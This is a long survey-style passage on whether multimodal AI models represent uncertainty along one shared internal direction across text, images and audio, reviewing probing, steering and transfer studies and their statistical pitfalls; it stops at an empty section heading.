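# Modality-independent uncertainty representations in multimodal models

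## What would it mean for a model to have one signal of its own uncertainty?

A multimodal model is an AI system that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as text, images, video or sound. Research on modality-independent uncertainty representations examines the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, looking for signs that the answer may be wrong or that the model lacks what it needs to get it right. Those numbers might hold a single signal of uncertainty that is the same for a sentence, a picture and a recording, or a separate signal for each modality. Psychologists study the corresponding question in people as supramodal confidence, meaning confidence that takes a common form for decisions based on different senses. Direct evidence on models is recent and comes from a few open-weight models, whose internal numbers outside researchers can inspect.

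Suppose a user asks a model which instrument a musician is playing. The user can type a description (she holds it under her chin and draws a bow across four strings), upload a photograph, or play a recording. The description fits a violin and a viola equally well. The photograph may be too dark to show the instrument's size, and the recording too noisy to make out its range. In each case, a good answer would be that it is a violin or a viola, but there isn't enough evidence to tell which. A model could give that answer all three times through unrelated internal processes, so its answers alone cannot show whether they depend on one uncertainty signal.

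### How pictures and sound become hidden states

A language model begins by replacing each token (a short piece of text) with a vector (a list of numbers). Pictures and sound must also reach it as vectors. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common design for images, in which an encoder turns the picture into vectors and a bridge module connects the encoder to the language model. The bridge, usually called a projector, is often just a few small layers. It converts the encoder's vectors into ones that the language model can process alongside text.

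*MiniCPM-o 4.5* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an omni-modal model, which takes text, images and audio into one network. Its vision encoder turns each slice of an image into 1,024 vectors of 1,152 numbers, and another module compresses these into 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers. Its audio encoder produces 50 vectors a second, which a projector reduces to 10 a second, also with 4,096 numbers each. The language model uses vectors of the same length for text. The ten-second recording of the instrument therefore takes up 100 positions in the input, and a photograph that fits into one slice takes up 64. In the small open model described in the *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026), placeholder tokens mark where the picture or sound belongs, and the projected vectors replace them.

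Newer systems either keep this scheme or combine the modalities at a different point. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes separate encoders for vision, general audio and spatial audio, whose outputs join the text in one sequence. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) passes images and sound through the same encoder, except for small modality-specific parts at its input and output. A common uncertainty signal for images and sound could in principle form in that encoder, before the input reaches the language model.

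Inside the language model, all the vectors go through the same stack of layers (36 in MiniCPM-o 4.5). Each layer updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Researchers often read the hidden state at the last position before the answer begins, because it can reflect the whole input, whatever its modality.

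A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space along which researchers assume some property varies. One way to find a direction is to average the hidden states for each of two groups of inputs and subtract one average from the other. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, did this with questions that a passage answers and questions that it does not. Researchers can then score a new hidden state by how far it lies along the resulting direction. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on hidden states, serves a similar purpose. Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, to change its behavior.

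The projector ensures that a dark photograph and a vague sentence both become 4,096-dimensional vectors in the same layers, but this doesn't guarantee a shared uncertainty signal. That many dimensions leave plenty of room for the model to represent uncertainty about each along a different direction. Whether the signal is shared may also depend on the layer. Lin and colleagues report that the intermediate layers of multimodal models seem to capture interactions between modalities best, while the upper layers often focus on local details or the text.

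### Four things that go by the name of uncertainty

Work on uncertainty in language models covers at least four different things, and a probe for one of them need not detect the others.

A *correctness signal* is internal information that predicts whether the model's own answer is right. To find one, researchers collect the model's answers, grade them, and train a probe to predict the grades from the hidden states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used a finer target, the share of correct answers over repeated attempts at the same question. The hidden state's position along a single direction correlated with that share at 0.80, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence.

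An *answerability signal* separates questions that the evidence can settle from those it cannot, regardless of what the model answers. In one of Lavi and colleagues' examples, a passage states that Norman architecture in England came before Early Gothic, and the question is what came after Early Gothic. The question counts as unanswerable because the passage does not contain the answer, even if a model learned the answer in training.

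A *truth direction* separates true from false statements given to a model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Researchers record the model's hidden state at the end of the sentence, so the model does not need to answer anything.

*Confidence stated in words*, such as "I am 90% sure", is an output. Some internal state must produce it, but that state need not be the correctness signal.

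The instrument example supplies a case in which each pair comes apart.

| Pair | A case in which they come apart |
|---|---|
| Correctness and answerability | A clear recording of a viola settles the question, and the model answers "violin". |
| Correctness and truth | The hidden state for "violas sound lower than violins" lies on the true side of the truth direction, yet the model still takes the viola for a violin. |
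| Correctness and stated confidence | The model answers "viola", rightly, and gives its confidence as 40%. |
| Answerability and truth | "She is playing a viola" is true, but the photograph is too dark to settle it. |
| Answerability and stated confidence | The photograph is entirely black, and the model names a cello with 95% confidence. |
| Truth and stated confidence | In the role of an ignorant music teacher, the model declares that violins have six strings, while the hidden state for that sentence lies on the false side. |

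Several of these gaps show up in measurements. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later either commit to the answer or withhold it. The study used AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In four models without extended reasoning, confidence on a verbal scale distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the calibrated probabilities the models assigned to their answers. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, the verbal ratings predicted the later decision to commit better than they predicted correctness. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found a similar split within conversations. In one model, stated confidence fell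 as the user kept talking, while the likelihood of the answer's wording often rose on the same turns.

A truth probe's classification of an answer can also differ from whether the answer is correct. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a probe trained on plain statements classified about 80% of answers sampled from a language model as true, but only 64% of those were correct. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

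Even the correctness signal is hard to isolate, because a model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined the exceptions and found that directions fitted to the usual contrast between right and wrong answers often scored endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones. A probe trained to detect correctness can therefore track the model's own judgement instead. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) guards against simpler shortcuts by attaching the word "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to predict whether the word fits. A wrong answer tagged "False" then counts as a positive case, so features such as answer length no longer help.

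### Missing evidence and missing knowledge

A model can also be uncertain for different reasons. If a photograph of a violin is dark, the evidence is poor, and a better photograph would help. But a model that has never encountered a nyckelharpa, a Swedish keyed fiddle, cannot name it even from a sharp photograph that shows everything needed to identify it. A reference book would help in that case, but another photograph would not.

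*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) studies missing evidence using short simulated physics videos in matched pairs, where a single change makes the outcome impossible to determine. When the prompt did not mention declining to answer, the sixteen models declined on only 3% to 49% of the unanswerable cases. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies missing knowledge using questions about events after the end of a model's training data, which have answers the model had no chance to learn. In that study, fluency did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The average log-probability of the tokens differed by only about 0.05 between the two groups, and the distributions overlapped heavily.

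An answerability signal should respond to the dark photograph but not to the nyckelharpa, while a correctness signal should respond to both, since both lead to errors. If researchers train a probe on typed trivia, where models mostly fail because they lack the knowledge, and then test it on dark photographs, they change both the modality and the reason for failure. If the probe did poorly, they couldn't tell which change was responsible.

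### Two senses of modality independence

"Modality-independent" has two meanings in this field. In one, the question stays the same while the *input channel* changes, meaning the modality in which the question or its evidence reaches the model. *Local or Escalate?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this sense by presenting 600 questions to speech-capable models, once as text and once as synthetic speech, and checking whether a probe trained on the text versions to detect wrong answers also works on the spoken ones. The wording is identical, so any difference comes from the channel.

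In the other sense, the *source of the deficit* changes, meaning the place where the needed information is missing or faulty. In some TRAPSBench videos, an opaque wall hides the decisive event. Others show a chaotic scene, such as tumbling dice, and stop before it resolves. In others, the video is intact but the question is faulty, for instance because it asks about a ball of a colour that never appears. The model receives the video and the typed question in the same way in every case.

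A model could have either kind of independence without the other. It might represent likely failure the same way for typed and spoken trivia, but represent a blocked view along a quite different direction. Or it might treat a blocked view and a false premise alike when the question is typed, but lose that common signal when someone reads the question aloud. Neither experiment can replace the other here, because He and colleagues load MiniCPM-o 4.5 without its vision encoder, so their results don't cover pictures, and Pramono and colleagues use no speech. The three versions of the instrument question mix the two kinds of independence, because a photograph and a recording differ in what information they leave out as well as in modality.

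### Three possible answers, and why they matter

The model may have *one shared signal* of uncertainty. A direction found with text questions would then work on images and audio without retraining, which researchers call transfer, and steering along it would have the same effect in every modality. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give some general reason to expect this. Their survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, collects evidence that even models trained separately on images, text and speech come to represent things in similar ways, though it lists the limits of this convergence among the open questions.

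A model may instead have *separate signals*, so that a probe trained on one modality does no better than chance on another. This is a natural starting assumption because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. A single shared signal would therefore require some training pressure to align the directions.

A model's uncertainty signals may also partly overlap. Two directions can share a component and differ in the rest, and Pramono and colleagues describe the visual and textual signals in one of their models as "related but not identical". Signals can also be separate in early layers and shared in later ones, which is how He and colleagues interpret their results for text and speech. Whether signals are shared may depend on whether they track correctness or answerability, and on whether the channel or the source of the deficit changes.

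If a model had one uncertainty signal shared across modalities, an operator could train a probe on labelled text and use it to monitor the model on every kind of input. This would help because, as He et al. point out, identifying a model's errors is cheap for typed questions but expensive for recorded speech. Video is probably worse, because someone must also decide which questions the footage could answer. If the signals were separate, a probe trained on text would still return a score for every photograph, but the score would not indicate the model's uncertainty, and the operator would need labelled photographs to discover this. If the signals partly overlapped, the probe would rank risky cases fairly well, but the threshold for flagging them would be wrong. Lavi et al. found a mild form of this problem within text. Their direction still separated answerable from unanswerable questions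 in new datasets, but the best threshold varied between datasets.

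## What tests would show that the signal is shared, and how can they mislead?

No single experiment can decide between shared, separate and partly overlapping signals. Researchers have five kinds of test, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Probes can read uncertainty within each modality.
2. A probe trained on one modality works on another without retraining.
3. The directions found in the two modalities are similar.
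4. Steering along one modality's direction changes behavior in the other.
5. The model itself relies on the signal when it decides whether to answer.

### Reading and transferring a signal

A logistic probe turns a hidden state h into a probability, for instance the probability that the answer is wrong:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by its learned weight in w, adds up the results, adds b, and uses σ to map the total to a value between 0 and 1. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) fits a probe of this form at each layer to predict whether an option in a multiple-choice question is correct.

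To test decoding within each modality, researchers train one probe on answers to typed questions and another on answers about photographs, then score each on new answers from its own modality. If either probe fails, there may be no linear signal to share. Success with both probes doesn't show that the signal is shared, because their weights may be unrelated.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model can use the information the probe detects. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) calls such information "present but inaccessible". A probe is a single matrix multiplication, so it tolerates vectors that differ somewhat from ordinary text vectors. The language model's layers are about 30 times more sensitive to such differences by the paper's measure. The paper compares upper limits on how badly the probe and the layers could degrade, so it shows that a gap between them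 can arise, but not that it must.

The transfer test keeps w and b fixed and applies the probe to the other modality, as He and colleagues did with typed and spoken questions. A high AUROC makes it unlikely that the two signals are unrelated, but it doesn't show that they are the same, because a small overlap between them can produce a fairly high score.

### What a cosine of 0.25 means

The difference-of-means direction described earlier has a simple formula:

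v = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

Here m₁ is the average hidden state for wrong answers, m₀ is the average for right ones, and dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. The cosine measures how closely two directions u and v agree:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose that hidden states for right and wrong answers about images form two clouds, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, and that their centers lie 4 standard deviations apart along the image direction. If the centers are d apart along the direction used for scoring, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The image direction therefore has an AUROC of about 0.998. Along a direction found with text questions, the noise is the same, but the distance between the centers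 is only 4 times the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

| Cosine between text and image directions | Separation seen by the text direction | AUROC on images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

At a cosine of 0.25, the text direction still ranks about three out of four pairs correctly. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are very unlikely to have a cosine that large, since theirs is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. But the text and image directions are also far from identical. Only about 6% (0.25²) of the image direction's squared length lies along the text direction.

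Random directions are a lenient standard, though, because hidden states do not spread evenly over all their dimensions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) measured what share of a direction separating correct from incorrect continuations lay within a particular set of other directions. The share was 0.018, above the 0.014 expected of a random direction but below the 0.023 average for directions fitted to shuffled labels, which carry no information about correctness. A cosine between two uncertainty directions also needs to be compared with cosines from directions fitted to meaningless labels.

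Cosine and transfer may also agree less closely than in the example. In the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, Pramono and colleagues found a cosine of 0.25 between the direction for blocked views and the direction for questions about unobservable details, yet probes transferred between the two with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.84. To reach 0.88 at that cosine, the example would need centers almost 7 standard deviations apart. Real noise is larger in some directions than in others, and a logistic probe can give the noisy directions less weight, so its w may differ from the difference of means. The best probes also came from different layers than the cosine. It is therefore useful to report both measures, preferably at the same layer.

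Hidden states from different modalities may also differ by a constant offset. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) examined encoders that learn to match pictures with captions and found that between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image vector and the average text vector lay along a single direction. Such an offset adds the same amount to the score of every image. *Hide and Seek* (2026) points out that adding a constant to image-text similarity scores does not change their relative ranking.

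A threshold chosen on text answers may fail on images even when the AUROC is unchanged. Suppose that in the example with a cosine of 0.25, an operator flags every answer whose score is above the midpoint between right and wrong text answers. If the image scores have the same midpoint, this threshold flags 69% of the wrong answers about images and 31% of the right ones. If an offset raises all image scores by 3 standard deviations, it flags over 99% of both, although the AUROC is still 0.76. Subtracting each modality's average hidden state may remove the offset without labels. This correction is imperfect when error rates differ between modalities, because the difference between the averages then reflects the mix of right and wrong answers as well as the modality.

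An offset can also inflate a score. For example, a test set might contain equal numbers of photographs and typed questions, and the model might get 50% of the photographs and 10% of the typed questions wrong. A probe that detects only whether the input is a photograph would then reach an AUROC of about 0.74 on the combined set, without any information about individual answers. Researchers can avoid this by computing the AUROC separately for each modality.

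### From steering to use

Additive steering follows this formula:

h′ = h + αv

The number α scales the vector v, and a negative α reverses its direction. A cross-modal test computes v from typed questions, adds αv while the model answers questions about photographs, and counts how often the model abstains. If the signal is shared, a positive α should raise the count, a negative α should lower it, and a random vector of the same length should have little effect.

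If the test succeeds, the direction influences behavior in both modalities, but it may still not represent uncertainty. A vector that only made the words "I don't know" more likely would also raise abstention for both typed questions and photographs. One check is whether a moderate push along the direction affects doubtful cases before clear ones, as a change in confidence should.

A failed test is even harder to interpret. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how long a model would reason about a mathematics problem, which they used as a measure of difficulty. They then shifted the hidden states of Qwen3.5-4B by two standard deviations along the probe's direction. The probe's predictions at later layers changed, but the length of the model's reasoning did not. They tried only one layer, one direction and one strength, while the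 probe used 20 to 50 dimensions. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction to improve a model's answers, and none changed its success rate consistently. A direction that works well for prediction can therefore work poorly for steering, and the best layer for prediction need not be the best for steering.

The strongest evidence would show that the model relies on the signal without outside intervention. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for this in text. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, calculated from its answer probabilities, predicted which questions it would decline in the second. The effect was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor they tested, including the question's difficulty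 and wording.

The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, with a vector built from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials. The model had answered correctly in all of these trials, so the vector could not simply reflect whether it was right. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to probability shifting between the abstention option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

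That breakdown is less informative than it looks, because the first measure includes the probability of the abstention option, which nearly determines whether the model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues also chose the trials for the vector by comparing confidence in the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the vector may partly encode a readiness to abstain. The prediction from the first round doesn't have this problem, because the models could not abstain when the researchers measured their confidence. A cross-modal version could score each photograph along the text direction while the model can't abstain, then check whether that score predicts abstention on the same photographs later, when it can, after accounting for difficulty.

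### High scores from the wrong source

Researchers usually train a probe at every layer and report the best score. If they choose the layer using labels from the target modality, some of that score reflects luck. Ishraq and colleagues give an example from a contest to predict whether a model's correct answer to a mathematics problem would survive changes to the problem. The contest's own probe baseline had a reported accuracy of 58.4%. Choosing the layer using other data lowered accuracy to 55.2%, and the average across layers was 50.1%, which is chance level.

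Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that they used target labels to choose the best of 37 layers for each transfer score. This can inflate the scores. Their smallest dataset has 202 matched pairs, so by a rough calculation, a useless probe's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The best of 37 independent useless probes would average about 0.56, well below the 0.81 to 0.88 they found for transfer between visual and textual deficits. But a probe may also pick up an irrelevant difference that happens to separate the target cases, and choosing the layer by its target score makes this more likely. Researchers can prevent both problems by choosing the layer on the source modality or on a separate part of the target data.

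Question difficulty is a more serious problem for claims about self-knowledge. Suppose a probe has learned that the model usually answers questions about obscure composers incorrectly. If someone reads those questions aloud, the topic stays the same, so the probe may transfer to speech even if the model doesn't represent how likely it is to answer correctly.

Kirin tested this explanation in Ouro-RLTT, a looped language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The model answered synthetic logic questions, and a probe read its hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. Across questions, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written.

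Much of that advantage disappeared once the comparison included difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 questions, token probabilities combined with simple features of the question, such as its length and proof depth, scored 0.681, while the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Combining everything raised the score to 0.734, but the confidence interval for this improvement of about 0.05 just included zero.

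Kirin then compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which kept difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. It therefore detected something besides difficulty, but that may not have been uncertainty internal to the model, because a simple classifier that used only the words of the question and those 48 tokens did equally well, at 75%. The probe's success was also concentrated in pairs where the wrong answer would arrive sooner than the right one, so it may have detected how soon the answer would arrive. On grade-school mathematics problems and on a related model, the within-question results were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

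TRAPSBench similarly holds the question fixed by pairing matched videos with the same question. A probe therefore can't separate the two videos by how difficult the wording is, but it could still rely on a visible feature, such as the wall that blocks the view. A probe that only detected walls would fail when the video was intact and the question was faulty, so transfer between blocked views and faulty questions is more informative than a high score on blocked views alone.

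Surface features of the answer can also mislead. In mathematics, for example, long solutions are wrong more often. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes on the reasoning of two Qwen3 models to predict whether the final answer was correct. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier given only eleven features of the text, including sentence length and how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

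The hidden states had a statistically clear advantage, but it was smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum for evidence of information in the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved prediction by about 0.04. After they removed the influence of five variables covering length, answer format and difficulty, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.73 and 0.72. The hidden states therefore seem to hold some information that these measurements miss, but much less than a comparison of 0.81 with chance would suggest.

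*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* recommends a similar comparison for features of the question. It trains a classifier on the year, subject, length and keywords of each question, and counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats this classifier. According to the paper, most probing studies omit this control. In a multimodal test, the classifier would also need the brightness of each picture and the length and noise level of each recording. Researchers must also keep related items in the same set when they split the data, since a recording that appears in both the training and test sets can reveal the answer.

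### Failed transfer from the wrong cause

A probe can fail on another modality's data because the model makes errors there for a new reason, but a change of subject matter or prompt can also make it fail. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared many kinds of uncertainty probe under matched conditions, all on text. Raw hidden states were hard to beat on data like the training data, but more structured or compressed features held up better on new datasets. Prompts and labeling methods also changed how the probes behaved.

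A relationship can reverse between two datasets even when both are in the same modality. Ishraq and colleagues used their estimate of problem difficulty to predict which correct answers would survive changes to the problem. On competition problems, the rule that answers to easier problems are more robust had an AUROC of 0.883. On another collection of mathematics problems, the same rule scored 0.346, which is worse than guessing. If the second collection had consisted of photographed problems, the result would have looked like strong evidence against a shared signal.

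A fair test needs at least one text-to-text comparison. Researchers can train a probe on one text dataset, then test it on a second text dataset and on an image version of each. If performance falls as much between the two text datasets as it does between text and images, the change of modality explains little of the drop. Presenting the same questions in both modalities isolates the effect of modality better, but a probe that detects only question difficulty could then easily pass the test.

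Transfer can also fail because the original probe was poor. Kirin tested probes that ranked finished candidate answers by quality, moving them between the four passes of the looped model. Probes trained on the first pass lost 0.11 to 0.21 in accuracy on the fourth, but probes trained on the fourth worked almost as well on the first as probes trained there. Both passes probably represent quality along much the same direction, but the signal in the first is so weak that a probe trained on it estimates that direction badly. If an image-trained probe failed on text, researchers would therefore need to test a text-trained probe on images before concluding that the signals were separate.

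### Is the signal about the model or about the question?

Different models tend to be confident about the same questions. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, with yes or no as the possible replies. On factual questions, a single pattern accounted for much of the variation in replies. The models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

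The judgements also contained little information about each model's particular strengths. When one model predicted that it could answer a factual question and another predicted that it could not, the first was barely more likely to do better, and this small advantage vanished among models of similar accuracy. On one set of factual questions, the average judgement of all the models predicted whether Claude 3 Haiku would be right with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for Haiku's own judgement averaged over 20 attempts. The apparent exception was a mathematics benchmark, but there the models trained to reason often solved the problem before judging whether they could.

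Given these results, an "uncertainty signal" may just be an estimate of how hard the question is for language models in general. One reply is that Moran and Whiting studied yes-or-no statements, which can leave out information in the hidden states. They found signs of this loss on three of the six benchmarks, where a simple classifier that used the question and the model's written reasoning about its confidence predicted success better than the model's final yes or no.

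In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted one model's errors from either its own hidden states or those of a different model given the same question. On complete test sets, a model's own states predicted its errors little or no better than the other model's states did. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe could predict one model's errors by tracking the other's.

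A further test used the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5%, which appeared in all nine comparisons and grew in deeper layers. This fits the idea that the states reflect whether that particular model has retrieved the fact. In mathematics, there was still no advantage. At least for facts, the evidence supports a modest signal about the model's own knowledge and a larger one about the question.

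A signal about the question may be enough for an operator who only wants to catch errors, but it can't show whether the model represents *its own* uncertainty in a common form. Researchers could test this across modalities with an approach based on the method of Ashuach and colleagues, using questions that one model answers correctly when typed and wrongly when spoken. After subtracting each modality's average, a probe that detected only difficulty would give both versions the same score. If the probe rated the spoken version as riskier, it would be responding to something about how the model handled that input, although the cause could simply be a noisy recording.

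## Is uncertainty one direction or several when the model handles only text?

A shared uncertainty signal should be easiest to find in text, because typed trivia and arithmetic questions both reach the language model as ordinary tokens, without passing through an encoder or projector. If a model represents likely failure along different directions for trivia and arithmetic, it is unlikely to have a single direction that also covers photographs and recordings. Even if one direction covers most text tasks, it may not extend to other modalities.

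### Early probes and what they measured

The first results were encouraging, but they concerned different notions of uncertainty. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) studied two probabilities. P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that an answer it has proposed is true. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer a question, which models were trained to predict without reference to any proposed answer. P(IK) generalized partly to new tasks, though its probabilities were less accurate there. It also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a hint, so it wasn't just a fixed estimate of how obscure the topic was.

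In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell gave true and false statements to two models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and recorded the hidden states at five of the 32 layers, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). They trained a small neural network to tell the true statements from the false ones, using five topics for training and a sixth for testing to check that it had not just learned the topics. This classifier predicted whether the statements a model read were true, not whether the model's own answers were correct. Because the classifier had several layers, it did not correspond to a single direction.

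*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that large enough language models represent the truth of factual statements linearly. It also introduced mass-mean probing, which builds on the difference-of-means direction.

Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, chose yet another target. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. If a share pᵢ of the answers has meaning i, then

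H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If a model answers "viola" ten times, the entropy of its answers is 0. If it answers "viola" five times and "violin" five times, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute, so Kossen and colleagues divided questions into high and low entropy and trained a linear probe to predict the category from a hidden state. Training the probe doesn't require grading the answers. But the probe measures inconsistency, so it isn't designed to detect errors that a model makes consistently, such as calling every viola a violin.

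### A direction for each dataset

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) asked whether directions for correctness are similar across subjects. They tested six pretrained models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 16 datasets covering commonsense, factual recall, lists of facts, school science, mathematics word problems and programming. For every layer and dataset, they fitted a logistic probe to predict whether the model's upcoming answer would be right, and used the probe's weights as that dataset's uncertainty vector.

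The probes did better than chance (0.5), but not very well. At the best layer for each dataset, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to 0.76 on two sets of factual questions. At layer 22, nearly all the vectors were close to perpendicular to one another. At layer 26, a probe usually did well on its own dataset and fell towards chance on the others.

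In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on any one of three sets of math word problems (GSM8K, ASDiv and SVAMP) also predicted whether the model would answer questions from the other two correctly. Probes trained on one set of factual questions likewise transferred to other factual sets, occasionally matching a probe trained on the target dataset. The uncertainty vectors therefore seem to be specific to broad types of task more than to individual datasets.

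Two features of the study may exaggerate the separation. It measured transfer by accuracy, which an offset between the hidden states for two tasks can lower even when the probe ranks the answers well. Estimating directions from limited data also tends to lower the cosine between them. The earlier example had Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. If two datasets with that noise shared exactly the same direction, and the centers of right and wrong answers were 2 standard deviations apart in each, difference-of-means directions estimated from 500 right and 500 wrong answers per dataset would have a cosine of only about 0.2.

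However, this kind of noise would not make transfer fail. In the example, each estimated direction would have an AUROC of about 0.73 on new answers from either dataset. A probe with a high AUROC on its own dataset and a low AUROC on another is therefore better evidence of separate signals than a low cosine.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained correctness probes on seven datasets, mainly using Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and measured transfer by AUROC. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer to the other datasets. Most cosines between probe directions were below 0.5, which they loosely call near-orthogonal, although random directions typically have cosines much closer to 0. The drops in AUROC support their conclusion better than the cosines do.

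They also trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, and performance still fell substantially. Even the best weighted sum of the other six directions, found using labelled answers from the seventh dataset, did worse than an unrestricted probe trained on that dataset. At least some of the information needed for the seventh dataset therefore lay outside the span of the other six directions.

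Uncertainty directions may differ between tasks partly because the tasks involve different notions of uncertainty. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means directions in 12 models, using 50 questions for each direction. Directions from different benchmarks of science and general knowledge agreed with one another, but were nearly perpendicular to those from TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

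On the knowledge benchmarks, the direction behaved like a readout of the model's choice of answer, and it was less accurate than the model's output in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, it was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models. A direction computed from the answers alone retained 96% of that accuracy and also worked on separate true and false statements. The TruthfulQA direction therefore looks mostly like a truth direction, while the other benchmarks yield something closer to the model's decision, so two perpendicular directions of this kind are not versions of one uncertainty signal.

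### How layer, difficulty and prompt move a truth direction

Even on simple statements, a truth direction can fail to generalize, depending on the layer it comes from. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* fits probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models, using statements about where cities are and equations with one to three operations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs close to 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

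One explanation is that the probes on early layers detected whether the city and country belonged together. When they do, a plain statement is true and a negated one is false. A study of layer 7 alone would have found opposite signals for plain and negated statements, while a study of the middle layers would have found a signal common to both. The best layer also depended on the task, with factual truth becoming readable in early to middle layers and the truth of equations only later.

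Probes also transferred poorly from easier statements to harder ones. A probe trained on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain the information. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. That result is harder to interpret, because under one of the prompts even a probe trained on the harder equations reached only 0.59. The harder statements were also longer, so length may account for some of the effect.

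Changing the prompt also changed the geometry. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Directions found with differently worded questions were closely aligned. Asking for a judgement also improved some transfer from arithmetic to facts. Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred weakly to factual statements without an instruction, but averaged 0.96 with one. A model may therefore use a more general representation when it has to judge a statement than when it only reads one. If so, researchers who ask a question in one modality but only present material in another could mistake a difference in prompts for a difference in modality.

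### Transfer between languages

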